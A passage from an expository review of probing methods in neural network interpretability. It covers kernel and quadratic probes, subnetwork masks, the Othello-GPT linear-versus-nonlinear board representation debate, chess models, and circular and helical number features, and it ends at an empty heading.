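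The squared distance this probe computes, (hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀBᵀB(hᵢ − hⱼ), is a quadratic function of the activations, though many papers call the probe linear because B is a linear map. Squared distances suit trees well because they can exactly match the number of steps between words. Suppose we give every edge of a tree its own unit vector, perpendicular to all the others, and place each word at the sum of the vectors on its path from the root. Two words that are k steps apart then differ by the sum of k perpendicular unit vectors, so by Pythagoras their squared distance is k.

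White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, considered it arbitrary to allow only a linear map. They replaced the dot product in the distance formula with other measures of similarity, called kernels. The most successful was the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which gives

d² = 2 − 2·exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² / 2σ²)

where σ is a constant. This probe has exactly as many trainable numbers as the original. They tested both on the last layer of multilingual BERT, measuring the percentage of tree edges recovered and the rank correlation between predicted and true distances:

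| Language | Edges, original (%) | Edges, RBF (%) | Correlation, original | Correlation, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| English | 58.0 | 62.8 | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 | 0.703 | 0.692 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 | 0.512 | 0.538 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 | 0.678 | 0.684 |

The RBF distance in White and colleagues' probe rises whenever the original distance rises, so with the same matrix B, both probes put all pairs of words in the same order. The minimum spanning tree and the rank correlation depend only on that order. For every RBF probe, there is therefore an original probe that gets exactly the same scores, although training didn't find it. This undermines their conclusion that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly.

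The likely reason is the training objective. The squared RBF distance can't exceed 2, so the probe can't match the true distance for any pair of words two or more steps apart. White and colleagues explain that the probe is therefore fitted mainly to close pairs. This should help it find edges, which connect words one step apart, but won't necessarily help it rank all the distances. The correlation improved in only three languages. They also tried a polynomial and a sigmoid kernel, which can change the order of the pairs. The polynomial kernel recovered more edges than the original probe only in English and Tamil, and the sigmoid kernel recovered fewer in every language.

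They also note that the RBF kernel resembles attention. If all the vectors Bh have length 1, the exponential in the formula is proportional to exp((Bhᵢ)·(Bhⱼ)/σ²), which is what an attention head computes if its key and query matrices both equal B. Real heads can use two different matrices, and Pimentel and colleagues found that forcing them to be equal loses information about the tree.

Pal and Pawar (2024, *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*) could not reproduce the kernel probes and designed their own, which transform each word's vector before measuring distances. Their RBF version recovered 69.7% of edges from BERT's last layer, compared with 66.7% for the original probe. On the larger BERT model the difference was only 0.7 points. Their printed formula gives each word a single number, which would put all the words on a line and turn every tree into an unbranched chain.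 Their program presumably applied the formula to each coordinate separately. Increasing the rank of B beyond 64 or 128 did not further improve any of their probes, so a fairly small subspace seems to be enough.

### Polynomial probes

A full quadratic probe has a weight for every square of a coordinate and every product of two coordinates, in addition to the linear terms:

s(h) = hᵀAh + w·h + c

A quadratic probe tests the hypothesis that the label depends on how features combine in pairs. If we write the two bits of the XOR example as −1 and 1, their product is 1 when they are equal and −1 when they differ, so a quadratic probe can compute XOR. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) embedded two such bits in 64-dimensional vectors with a random linear map and a shift. The quadratic probe reached 100% accuracy, while the linear probe stayed at 50%.

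Polynomials of higher degree multiply more coordinates together. Lee and Kondor placed 2N points evenly around a circle and gave neighbours opposite labels. When N = 2, the points are the corners of the XOR square. For every N from 2 to 8, polynomials of degree N − 1 were at chance, while polynomials of degree N were right at least 98.5% of the time. This is because a correct score has to change sign 2N times around the circle, and a polynomial of degree N − 1 can cross zero there at most 2(N − 1) times.

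Some probes are quadratic, though not obviously so. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, studied image classifiers trained on partly random labels. Their probe finds a subspace for each class that contains most of the variation in that class's activations. It then assigns a new activation h to the class whose subspace forms the smallest angle with h. If P is the projection onto a class's subspace, the squared cosine of that angle is hᵀPh/‖h‖². The denominator is the same for every class, so the probe compares the quadratic scores hᵀPh. The underlying hypothesis is that classes differ in the subspace their activations occupy. A linear probe did better in some cases, especially with many wrong labels, but worse in others, notably in many runs of ResNet-18.

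The main drawback of a full quadratic probe is its size. These are the numbers of adjustable parameters for activations with 4,096 coordinates and a single score:

| Probe | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Linear | 4,097 |
| Product of two linear forms, (u·h)(v·h) | 8,192 |
| MLP with 2 hidden units | 8,197 |
| Structural probe of rank 64 | 262,144 |
| MLP with 256 hidden units | 1,049,089 |
| Full quadratic | 8,394,753 |
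| Bilinear, for a pair of activations | 16,777,217 |

The full quadratic probe has eight times as many parameters as the MLP with 256 hidden units. It is a linear probe on the coordinates, their squares and their products, so Cover's counting argument applies to it. If those inputs are in general position, it can fit arbitrary labels on more than 8 million examples. A probe limited to a simple kind of function can therefore still memorise a very large number of labels.

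A full quadratic probe is slow to train. On a language model with 512-dimensional activations, Lee and Kondor needed 44 minutes to train one to tell singular from plural words, compared with 38 seconds for a linear probe. The quadratic probe was 91.7% accurate and the linear probe 91.9%. At 768 dimensions, training a full quadratic probe was beyond their computing budget.

They therefore prefer a much smaller quadratic probe, which multiplies two linear scores and adds a third:

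s(h) = (u·h + a)(v·h + b) + w·h + c

A probe that includes one product of two linear functions has 12,291 parameters at 4,096 dimensions. It tests the hypothesis that the label depends on a single interaction between two linearly readable quantities. A probe with r such products has rank r.

### Why the choice of coordinates should not matter

Lee and Kondor want to derive the right probe families from a principle instead of choosing them by habit. They begin with two models that give exactly the same output scores for every input. Let h and h′ be the models' final activations, both with d coordinates, and let Λ and Λ′ be the matrices that turn these activations into scores. Leaving out constants for the moment, we have

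Λ′h′ = Λh

for every input. We now choose d outputs whose rows in Λ are linearly independent. If the activations span the whole space, the corresponding rows in Λ′ are independent too. Call these two square matrices M and M′. Then M′h′ = Mh, so

h′ = (M′)⁻¹Mh

The same invertible matrix G converts h to h′ for every input. If the output layers have constants, h′ may also be shifted by a vector b, so h′ = Gh + b. This is called an affine change of coordinates.

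Since nothing in the outputs favours one set of coordinates over the other, Lee and Kondor argue that a property shouldn't count as readable in one and unreadable in the other. If a probe family contains f(h), it should also contain f(Gh + b) for every invertible G and every b. Linear probes meet this condition, because

w·(Gh + b) + c = (Gᵀw)·h + (w·b + c)

is another linear probe. A quadratic probe that may use only certain products does not. If h₁ + h₂ takes the place of h₁, then h₁² becomes h₁² + 2h₁h₂ + h₂², which may include products that the probe isn't allowed to use.

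Lee and Kondor acknowledge that the argument establishes this freedom only for the last layer. Inside a feed-forward network, ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so mixing the coordinates generally changes the result. The network makes some coordinates special there, so a probe that depends on them may be reasonable.

Their theorem adds a second condition, meant to keep probes shallow, that the family must be a finite-dimensional linear space. Any weighted sum of probes in the family must also belong to it, and a finite number of probes must be enough to build all the others this way. Lee and Kondor prove that, apart from the family containing only the zero function, the only families of continuous functions that meet both conditions are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives the linear probes and degree 2 the full quadratic ones.

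The idea of the proof is easiest to see with one coordinate x. Suppose the family contains eˣ. Stretching the coordinate gives e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on, and none of these is a weighted sum of the others, so the family can't be finite-dimensional. Now suppose it contains x². Shifting the coordinate gives (x + 1)², and subtracting x² leaves 2x + 1. Shifting and subtracting again leaves the constant 2, so the family also contains x and the constants. The full proof shows that finite dimension and stability under shifts leave only polynomials, exponentials, waves, and their sums and products. Stability under stretching then rules out everything except the polynomials.

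### Does the theorem exclude MLPs?

Lee and Kondor describe the polynomials as the unique hierarchy of shallow probes that are stable under changes of coordinates. But MLPs with a fixed number of hidden units are stable too. After a change of coordinates, the input to the hidden units is

W₁(Gh + b) + c₁ = (W₁G)h + (W₁b + c₁)

which is the input to another MLP of the same width. What excludes MLPs is the demand for a linear space. The sum of two MLPs with 256 hidden units generally needs 512.

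The low-rank probes that Lee and Kondor recommend fail the same test. Both h₁² and h₂² are products of two linear forms, but their sum isn't, because with two coordinates the sum is zero only at the origin, while a product of linear forms is zero along a whole line. Adding linear terms doesn't help, because the quadratic part would still have to factor. The theorem therefore supports linear and full quadratic probes, but gives no reason to prefer a low-rank quadratic probe to a small MLP.

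One could relax the condition to require only that the family fit inside some finite-dimensional linear space that is stable under changes of coordinates. Low-rank quadratic probes would then pass, because the full quadratic family is such a space. MLPs would still fail, because no finite-dimensional space contains all weighted sums of ReLU units. But this makes finite dimension the test of simplicity, and at 4,096 coordinates the space of quadratic functions has more than 8 million dimensions. It is hard to see why a probe from that space should count as shallow when an MLP with two hidden units does not.

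A more practical argument against MLPs is that their performance after training can depend heavily on the choice of coordinates. Lee and Kondor reduced activations from a small language model to 29 dimensions, applied 20 random changes of coordinates, and retrained each kind of probe after each change. The rank-1 quadratic probe had an average AUROC of 0.985, with a standard deviation across coordinate systems of 0.001. An MLP of similar size averaged 0.848, with a standard deviation of 0.188. This instability comes from training, since rewriting W₁ would have carried the first MLP over to the new coordinates exactly. Training can also make a linear probe's results depend on the coordinates, because the usual penalty on ‖w‖² changes with them, although the linear probes in this experiment hardly varied.

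### What the agreement experiment measures

The largest gain that Lee and Kondor report is on subject–verb agreement, where the label is whether a subject and a verb have the same number (both singular or both plural). They first trained 30 linear probes for simpler grammatical features, such as number, tense and part of speech. They applied these probes to the subject and to the verb, which gave 60 scores for each pair, and trained a second probe on the scores. The results, in AUROC, come from three sizes of the language model Pythia:

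| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-1 quadratic | Rank-1 gain over linear (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 |

The full quadratic probe did worse than the rank-1 probe because it overfitted. It used 1,830 squares and products but had only 4,000 training pairs, on which its AUROC was at least 0.995.

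The large gain over the linear probe isn't evidence that Pythia represents agreement. Lee and Kondor took each subject and verb from different sentences, so the probe couldn't use clues about whether the words belonged together. The model had therefore never processed the two words together and could not have compared them. The quadratic probe made the comparison by multiplying two numbers that linear probes had already read. Checking agreement this way is the XOR problem with the two bits in separate activations.

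The experiment also does not show that rank-1 probes beat bilinear ones on raw activations. Lee and Kondor included a baseline that they call bilinear, which scored between 0.694 and 0.723, but it multiplied each coordinate of the subject's activation only by the same coordinate of the verb's. This leaves out nearly all the products in hᵢᵀAhⱼ. It also makes the result depend on the choice of coordinates, which Lee and Kondor advise against on theoretical grounds. A fairer comparison would train (u·hᵢ)(v·hⱼ) directly on the two activations.

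The same caution applies to their experiment on how the required degree varies across layers. They gave two Pythia models texts such as "A is true. B is false. C is true." At all six layers tested in each model, the XOR of two of these statements required a polynomial of degree 2, and the XOR of all three required degree 3. Lee and Kondor conclude that the degree depends on the task, not the layer. But their polynomials received only the linear probes' scores for A, B and C. If a layer had computed the XOR and stored it in a separate coordinate, those scores would probably not have included it.

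### Masking the network's own weights

The subnetwork probe of Cao and colleagues doesn't fit neatly into an order of expressiveness, because it changes the network instead of adding a nonlinear function on top. If g(x; φ) is the network's activation for input x with weights φ, the probe computes

classifier(g(x; φ ⊙ Z))

where Z is a mask that multiplies each weight by 0 or 1. Training chooses the mask and a small classifier, while the weights that remain keep their original values. The hypothesis is that the network already contains a part that can do the task once we switch off the rest.

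Gradient descent can't choose directly between 0 and 1, so each mask value starts as a random number between them, drawn from a distribution that training can adjust. A penalty on the number of active weights pushes the values towards 0. In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues masked whole neurons, which took 55,296 on-off choices for BERT, compared with about 1.2 million weights in their MLP probe.

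They ran both probes on trained BERT, on a copy with random layers but the original word vectors, and on a completely random copy. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging, dependency parsing, and finding the names of people, places and organisations. A good probe should score high on the trained network and low on the random ones (all scores in percent):

| Task | Probe | Trained | Random layers | All random |
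|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Dependency parsing | Subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Dependency parsing | MLP | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names | Subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Names | MLP | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that subnetwork probes are better than MLP probes at finding properties and worse at learning the task themselves. The first claim holds for all three tasks. The second holds clearly for names, but for parts of speech the subnetwork probe scored higher than the MLP on both random networks. Parsing provides the best evidence for the method. There the subnetwork probe scored 10 points higher than the MLP on trained BERT but almost the same when the layers were random, so its lead must depend on what BERT's layers learned in training.

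It is less clear that the network "already" does the task, because choosing which weights to remove is itself a way of learning. Cao and colleagues cite work by Mallya and colleagues, who used a mask to adapt an image classifier to new tasks. The masked network also produces activations that the full network may never produce, so a good score doesn't show that a property is present in the original activations.

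The location of the surviving weights gives some reason to think that the masks found existing structure. In trained BERT, these weights were concentrated in lower layers for parts of speech, higher for dependency parsing and higher still for names, the same order that earlier work with ordinary probes had found. When the layers were random, the surviving weights were spread evenly.

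## Was the Othello model's board encoded nonlinearly?

The best-known dispute over linear and nonlinear probes concerns a small network trained on the board game Othello. An MLP probe could decode the discs on the board from the network's activations, but a linear probe could not, so the researchers who trained the network concluded that it stored the board nonlinearly. Within months, other researchers changed the labels and trained a linear probe that decoded the board almost perfectly.

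### The first probes

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour. All the trapped discs then change colour, so one move can affect distant squares. A disc may change colour many times during a game.

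In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, called Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello. Its input was only a list of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares outside the centre, and it never received the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

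They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. These are the lowest and highest error rates across the eight layers (in percent):

| Network | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 to 28.9 | 25.4 to 26.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 to 24.3 | 9.4 to 12.8 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 to 23.1 | 1.7 to 11.3 |

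The MLP was barely better than the linear probe on the untrained network, although that network's activations also carry information about the moves. So the trained network must have done most of the computation needed to get the board from the moves. But this comparison can't rule out that the MLP added one easy step to a computation the network had almost finished.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the network used the board. They chose a new board B′ that differed from the real one in a single square, and changed the activation x by gradient descent until the MLP probe reported B′:

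x ← x − α · (gradient of the probe's loss on B′ with respect to x)

α sets the size of each step. They edited the activation at the latest move, first at layer 4 and then at every later layer, because information from before the edit would otherwise re-enter the computation. For a new board with N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

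Over 1,000 edits, the network averaged 0.12 such errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. So the MLP probe had found something the network's predictions depended on. Since the linear probe had failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

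### From colours to owners

In a weekend project described in the 2023 blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda started from individual neurons instead of probes. Some fired on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to detect a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and the opposite colors on even-numbered moves. Black normally plays the odd-numbered moves, so in both cases D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held a disc of the player to move.

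The neuron's weights suggested that it also required C0 to be empty (the post numbers the columns from 0). The three squares lie on a diagonal, so the player to move can then place a disc on C0 and trap the one on D1. Othello-GPT has to predict moves for both players, and this rule is the same for both if we describe the discs as "mine" and "yours", so one neuron can check it on every turn. If the network represented discs as black and white, it would need one neuron for black's turns and another for white's.

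Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested this systematically. They relabelled every square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", counting black discs as "mine" at odd-numbered moves and white discs as "mine" at even-numbered ones. These are the probes' accuracies on the network trained on random games (in percent):

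| Layer | Linear, black/white/empty | MLP, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

With the new labels, the linear probe was more accurate at every layer than the MLP had been with the old ones.

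The linear probe also made editing the board simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned an opponent's disc into one belonging to the player to move by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activation at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 with no edit. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction.

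Researchers had expected different results. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the MLP probe was computing something from an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original paper, had expected a truly nonlinear one. Wattenberg later co-wrote the paper that reported the linear representation.

### Why the colour labels hid the board

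For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. If we write black as +1 and white as −1, the disc's colour is

c = m · p

For example, an opponent's disc on white's turn has c = (−1)(−1) = +1, so it is black. This product is XOR again, with m and p as the two bits, so a linear probe can't compute it even if it can read both bits.

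To pick out black discs, the probe would need to weight m positively on black's turns and negatively on white's. Nanda found this pattern when he trained a linear colour probe only on odd-numbered moves. The probe was almost perfect on those moves, and it worked reasonably well on even-numbered moves if its answers for black and white were swapped.

The algebra also explains why the linear colour probe was about 75% accurate. Whether a square is empty doesn't depend on whose turn it is, and Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention heads. About 53% of squares were empty in the data that Li and colleagues used. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc would be right 53% + 47%/2 ≈ 76% of the time.

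An MLP again needs only two hidden units for each square:

m · p = ReLU(m + p) + ReLU(−m − p) − 1

The formula also covers empty squares if we set m = 0 for them, since one unit then returns 1 and the result is 0. Nanda suspected that the original MLP had learned something like this. That was a guess about the probe's weights, but the formula shows that the missing step takes very little computation.

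The MLP probe therefore correctly showed that the activations determined the whole board and that the network had done the hard part, which is keeping track of all the flips. But it was misleading about the form of the representation, because the probe itself could have computed the last nonlinear step. The gradient edits may have worked so well because they changed m, the disc's owner. With the player to move held fixed, that is the only way to change m · p.

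The linear probe's result was also correct, since colour isn't linearly decodable from these activations. The mistake was to conclude from it that the board had no simple linear form. Nanda and colleagues therefore describe their findings as adding to the earlier ones, not contradicting them.

We can't tell from the algebra alone which label is the natural one, because p² = 1 implies that m = c · p is also true. If a network stored colour and the player to move, colour would be linearly decodable and ownership would be an XOR of the two. We only know that Othello-GPT is not such a network because linear probes decode ownership with over 99% accuracy and colour with about 75%.

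### Can relabelling make anything linear?

If researchers can change the label whenever a linear probe fails, they risk making the claim of linearity empty, because any linear function of an activation is linearly decodable when its output is the label. Nanda and colleagues raise a related worry. Suppose a network calculates gravity and one of its neurons holds the square of the distance between two objects. We could say the neuron represents distance nonlinearly or squared distance linearly, and the second description may be the more natural one because Newton's law uses the square. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

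In Othello, the ownership label has support that a label invented just to fit a linear probe would lack. The rules have the same form for both players only when stated in terms of ownership, and the layer-5 neuron seems to combine ownership features directly. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. The researchers still had to think of the right label, though. Nanda found it by looking at neurons, and no probe for colour would have suggested it.

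### Forced passes

Labelling discs by odd and even move numbers assumes that the players always alternate. They usually do, but a player who has no legal move misses a turn, and the opponent moves again (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026, *From States to Dynamics*). After such a pass, black plays the even-numbered moves until the next pass, and the odd–even rule mislabels the opponent's discs as "mine". The equation c = m · p still holds, but p no longer follows from the move number.

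Othello-GPT's input doesn't mark passes. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested the original network on 1,000 new games and found that its top prediction was legal 99.94% of the time overall and 98.67% of the time after a pass. If the network had relied on strict alternation, it would have predicted moves for the wrong player after a pass, so it must usually be able to detect passes from the earlier moves.

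If the network represents ownership correctly after a pass, a probe that reads it correctly will disagree with labels based on odd and even moves and be scored as wrong. Nanda and colleagues found that their probes became less accurate towards the end of the game, when passes are most likely, so some of that drop could come from wrong labels. They suggest other explanations, including that the network may not need the whole board by then. In the second half of the game, it often computed the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board.

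### How much the colour probes had found

Garg also asked how well one could predict the board without following any flips. The comparison used no activations at all. A classifier received only simple facts about the move list, such as whether anyone had played on a square, which player it was and how many moves ago. This amounts to the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. The table gives the accuracy of this classifier and of probes on Othello-GPT (in percent):

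| Labels | Classifier without flips | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white/empty | 80 | 74 | 89 |
| Mine/yours/empty | 81 | 99 | 98 |

The linear colour probe was less accurate than a record of who had played where, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. With the ownership labels, the linear probe closed 92% of the gap between that record's accuracy and a perfect score.

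The MLP colour probe closed only 45% of the gap. It was also much less accurate than the one in the original study, probably because Garg trained each probe on only about 4,700 positions per square. That was plenty for a linear probe on ownership. A probe trained on an unsuitable label can therefore need more data as well as more expressiveness. The MLP's result on this small dataset would have suggested that the network's board was rather inaccurate, when it was nearly perfect.

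### Re-examinations since 2025

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiment to seven language models and criticised the reliance on probes. They argue that a probe may succeed because of spurious correlations, that separate probes for separate squares don't show that a model arranges the squares into a board, and that probes test only the properties researchers think of. The last criticism comes closest to what went wrong with the colour labels.

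Their alternative was to align the internal representations of different models and measure how similar they were, so nobody had to choose between "black" and "mine" beforehand. But similarity between models doesn't show what they represent, since two models would align well whether they both stored ownership or both stored colour. The method can support the claim that models learn a common board, but it can't replace the probes that showed how Othello-GPT encodes it.

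Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, took up the question of how the squares fit together. An ordinary linear probe for the whole board has 192 unrelated weight vectors, one for each of the three states of each of the 64 squares. Their probe builds the weights from shared parts instead. It learns a vector r for each square, a vector f for each state, and a linear map M that turns the activation h into a matrix. The score for square s being in state c is

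rₛᵀ M(h) f_c

This probe had 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe, and both reached about 99% accuracy. The formula multiplies three terms, but r and f are constants after training, so each score is still a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. The probe is therefore a restricted linear probe, and its success means that an even narrower family of probes can decode the board than the linear result had shown.

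The learned vectors for the squares lay on a saddle-shaped surface that kept the rows and columns in order. This partly answers the objection about separate squares. However, some of the pattern may come from correlations between neighbouring squares, which Li and colleagues suggested might produce such shapes. They had seen a jumbled version of the board's grid in the weights of probes on an untrained network.

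Ownership coding also appears in other networks and under other rules. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Hazineh and colleagues found linear board representations even in transformers with one layer and one attention head. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on variants of Othello, including one in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked for every variant. In networks trained on two games, a probe trained on one game could be used to edit the network's representation of the other game's board almost as well as that game's own probe. But all these games give both players the same rules, so the results don't show how a network would represent the board if the players had different rules.

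A linearly decodable board also doesn't mean the network has a general understanding of the game. According to *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), models trained on Othello almost always give legal moves but don't generalise according to the state of the board when fine-tuned on small new tasks.

### Does the same hold for chess?

Some engineers build the player's perspective into a network. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a chess network that receives the board turned to face the side to move, so it never has to convert each piece's colour into which player owns it.

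Linear probes for absolute colour, which failed on Othello-GPT, have worked on networks that read only lists of chess moves. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 such networks and probed for the absolute colour and type of the piece on each square. Their linear probes were about as accurate as those in earlier work by Karvonen, which used labels relative to the player. If the networks had stored only ownership and the player to move, the linear probes for colour should have failed. One likely reason for the difference from Othello is that chess pieces never change sides, so a network can track a piece's colour from its starting square.

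The chess boards also seemed to affect the networks' predictions less. In one test, an opponent chose legal moves that made the board probe as inaccurate as possible. If the network used the board that the probe read to choose its moves, it should have made more illegal moves against this opponent than against one that played at random. But a network trained on 10 million random games to predict the next token made an illegal move in 54.1% of games against this opponent and in 67.3% against the random one. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks, the board recovered by the probe has no causal role in predicting the next token.

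## Do networks store features that linear probes cannot read?

Linear probes could read the Othello board once researchers labelled it by owner, and many researchers expect the same of most features. According to the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues made popular in 2022, neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

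The strong version of the hypothesis covers every feature that a network uses, so a single counterexample refutes it. The weak version covers only some features, so its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as a feature it doesn't cover. Lee, Canby and colleagues therefore propose testing one feature at a time, by checking whether a linear probe can predict it with an average loss of at most ε for a given model, layer and set of inputs. This test doesn't show whether the network uses the feature.

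### Three meanings of "nonlinear"

Researchers have called features nonlinear for at least three different reasons:

1. The feature takes up several dimensions. A place on a map needs both a latitude and a longitude, so no single direction can hold it.
2. The feature's values lie on a curve, such as a circle.
3. No linear map recovers the feature. The XOR of two bits is an example, if the activation holds only the bits themselves.

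Linear probes fail only on the last of these. Two linear probes can read latitude and longitude, and linear probes can also read the coordinates of a point on a curve.

### Days of the week on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched language models for features that need more than one dimension. They excluded any feature that a rotation could split into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A circle passes this test because a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position. They found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

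To find the circle of days in a given layer, they trained a "circular probe". If we number the days from 0 to 6, the probe's target for day k is

circle(k) = (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

The probe projects the activation onto the five directions in which activations vary most, then multiplies the result by a two-row matrix. Both steps are linear, so the circular probe is a pair of linear probes, one for the cosine and one for the sine.

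A linear classifier can also name the day. With x and y for the two coordinates, let the score for day k be

x·cos(2πk/7) + y·sin(2πk/7)

For an activation at day j, the score for day k is cos(2π(j − k)/7), which is 1 for the correct day and at most about 0.62 for any other. But a straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so a linear yes-or-no probe on these two coordinates can only pick out consecutive days. It can recognise "Saturday or Sunday" but not "Monday, Wednesday or Friday". A linear probe on the whole activation may still recognise the second set, because other coordinates can also distinguish the days.

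Engels and colleagues tested whether the models use the circle to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". They changed an activation's circle coordinates to those of another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the other day's entire activation. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, compared with 31 for Mistral and 29 for Llama.

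It is less clear that the days lie on a continuous curve. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had about as much effect.

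Gupta and colleagues then asked the model to predict an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation for "Wednesday" halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. Moving it equally far along a separate direction for time of day changed the prediction by one to two hours. They conclude that the days are seven separate states arranged in a circle. Linear probes can tell these states apart and read the time of day from its own direction.

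### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more complicated curve in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the activation for a whole number a from 0 to 99 as h = C·B(a), where C is a matrix and

B(a) = (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first entry grows steadily, and each cosine and sine pair goes once around a circle every T numbers. Together they form a generalised helix.

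The helix is a nonlinear function of the number, but a linear map can recover the helix's coordinates from the activation. If the columns of C are linearly independent, multiplying h by (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ gives B(a) exactly. (We can leave out the sine for T = 2 because it is zero at every whole number.) A linear probe can therefore read the number. It can also read whether the number is even, because cos(πa) is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. It can read the last digit from the circle with T = 10, just as it reads the day of the week.

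To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave them a problem with a different number, inserted the fitted helix for the original number, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. They compared this with inserting the original number's whole activation, or only its nine main directions of variation:

| Task | Whole activation | Nine main directions | Helix |
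|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a / 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix did better than the nine directions on three tasks and worse on the other three, so the models probably also represent numbers in other ways. A linear probe might still be able to read those other representations.

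Addition shows where a linear probe would fail. Rotating one angle by another requires products:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

For T = 2 this is XOR again, because a + b is odd if and only if exactly one of a and b is odd. A linear probe that can read only the helices for a and b can't determine whether their sum is odd. In GPT-J, attention heads bring both helices to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14, and the feed-forward networks of layers 14 to 18 build a new helix for a + b. A linear probe could read from that helix whether the sum is odd.

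### Tokens stored by magnitude

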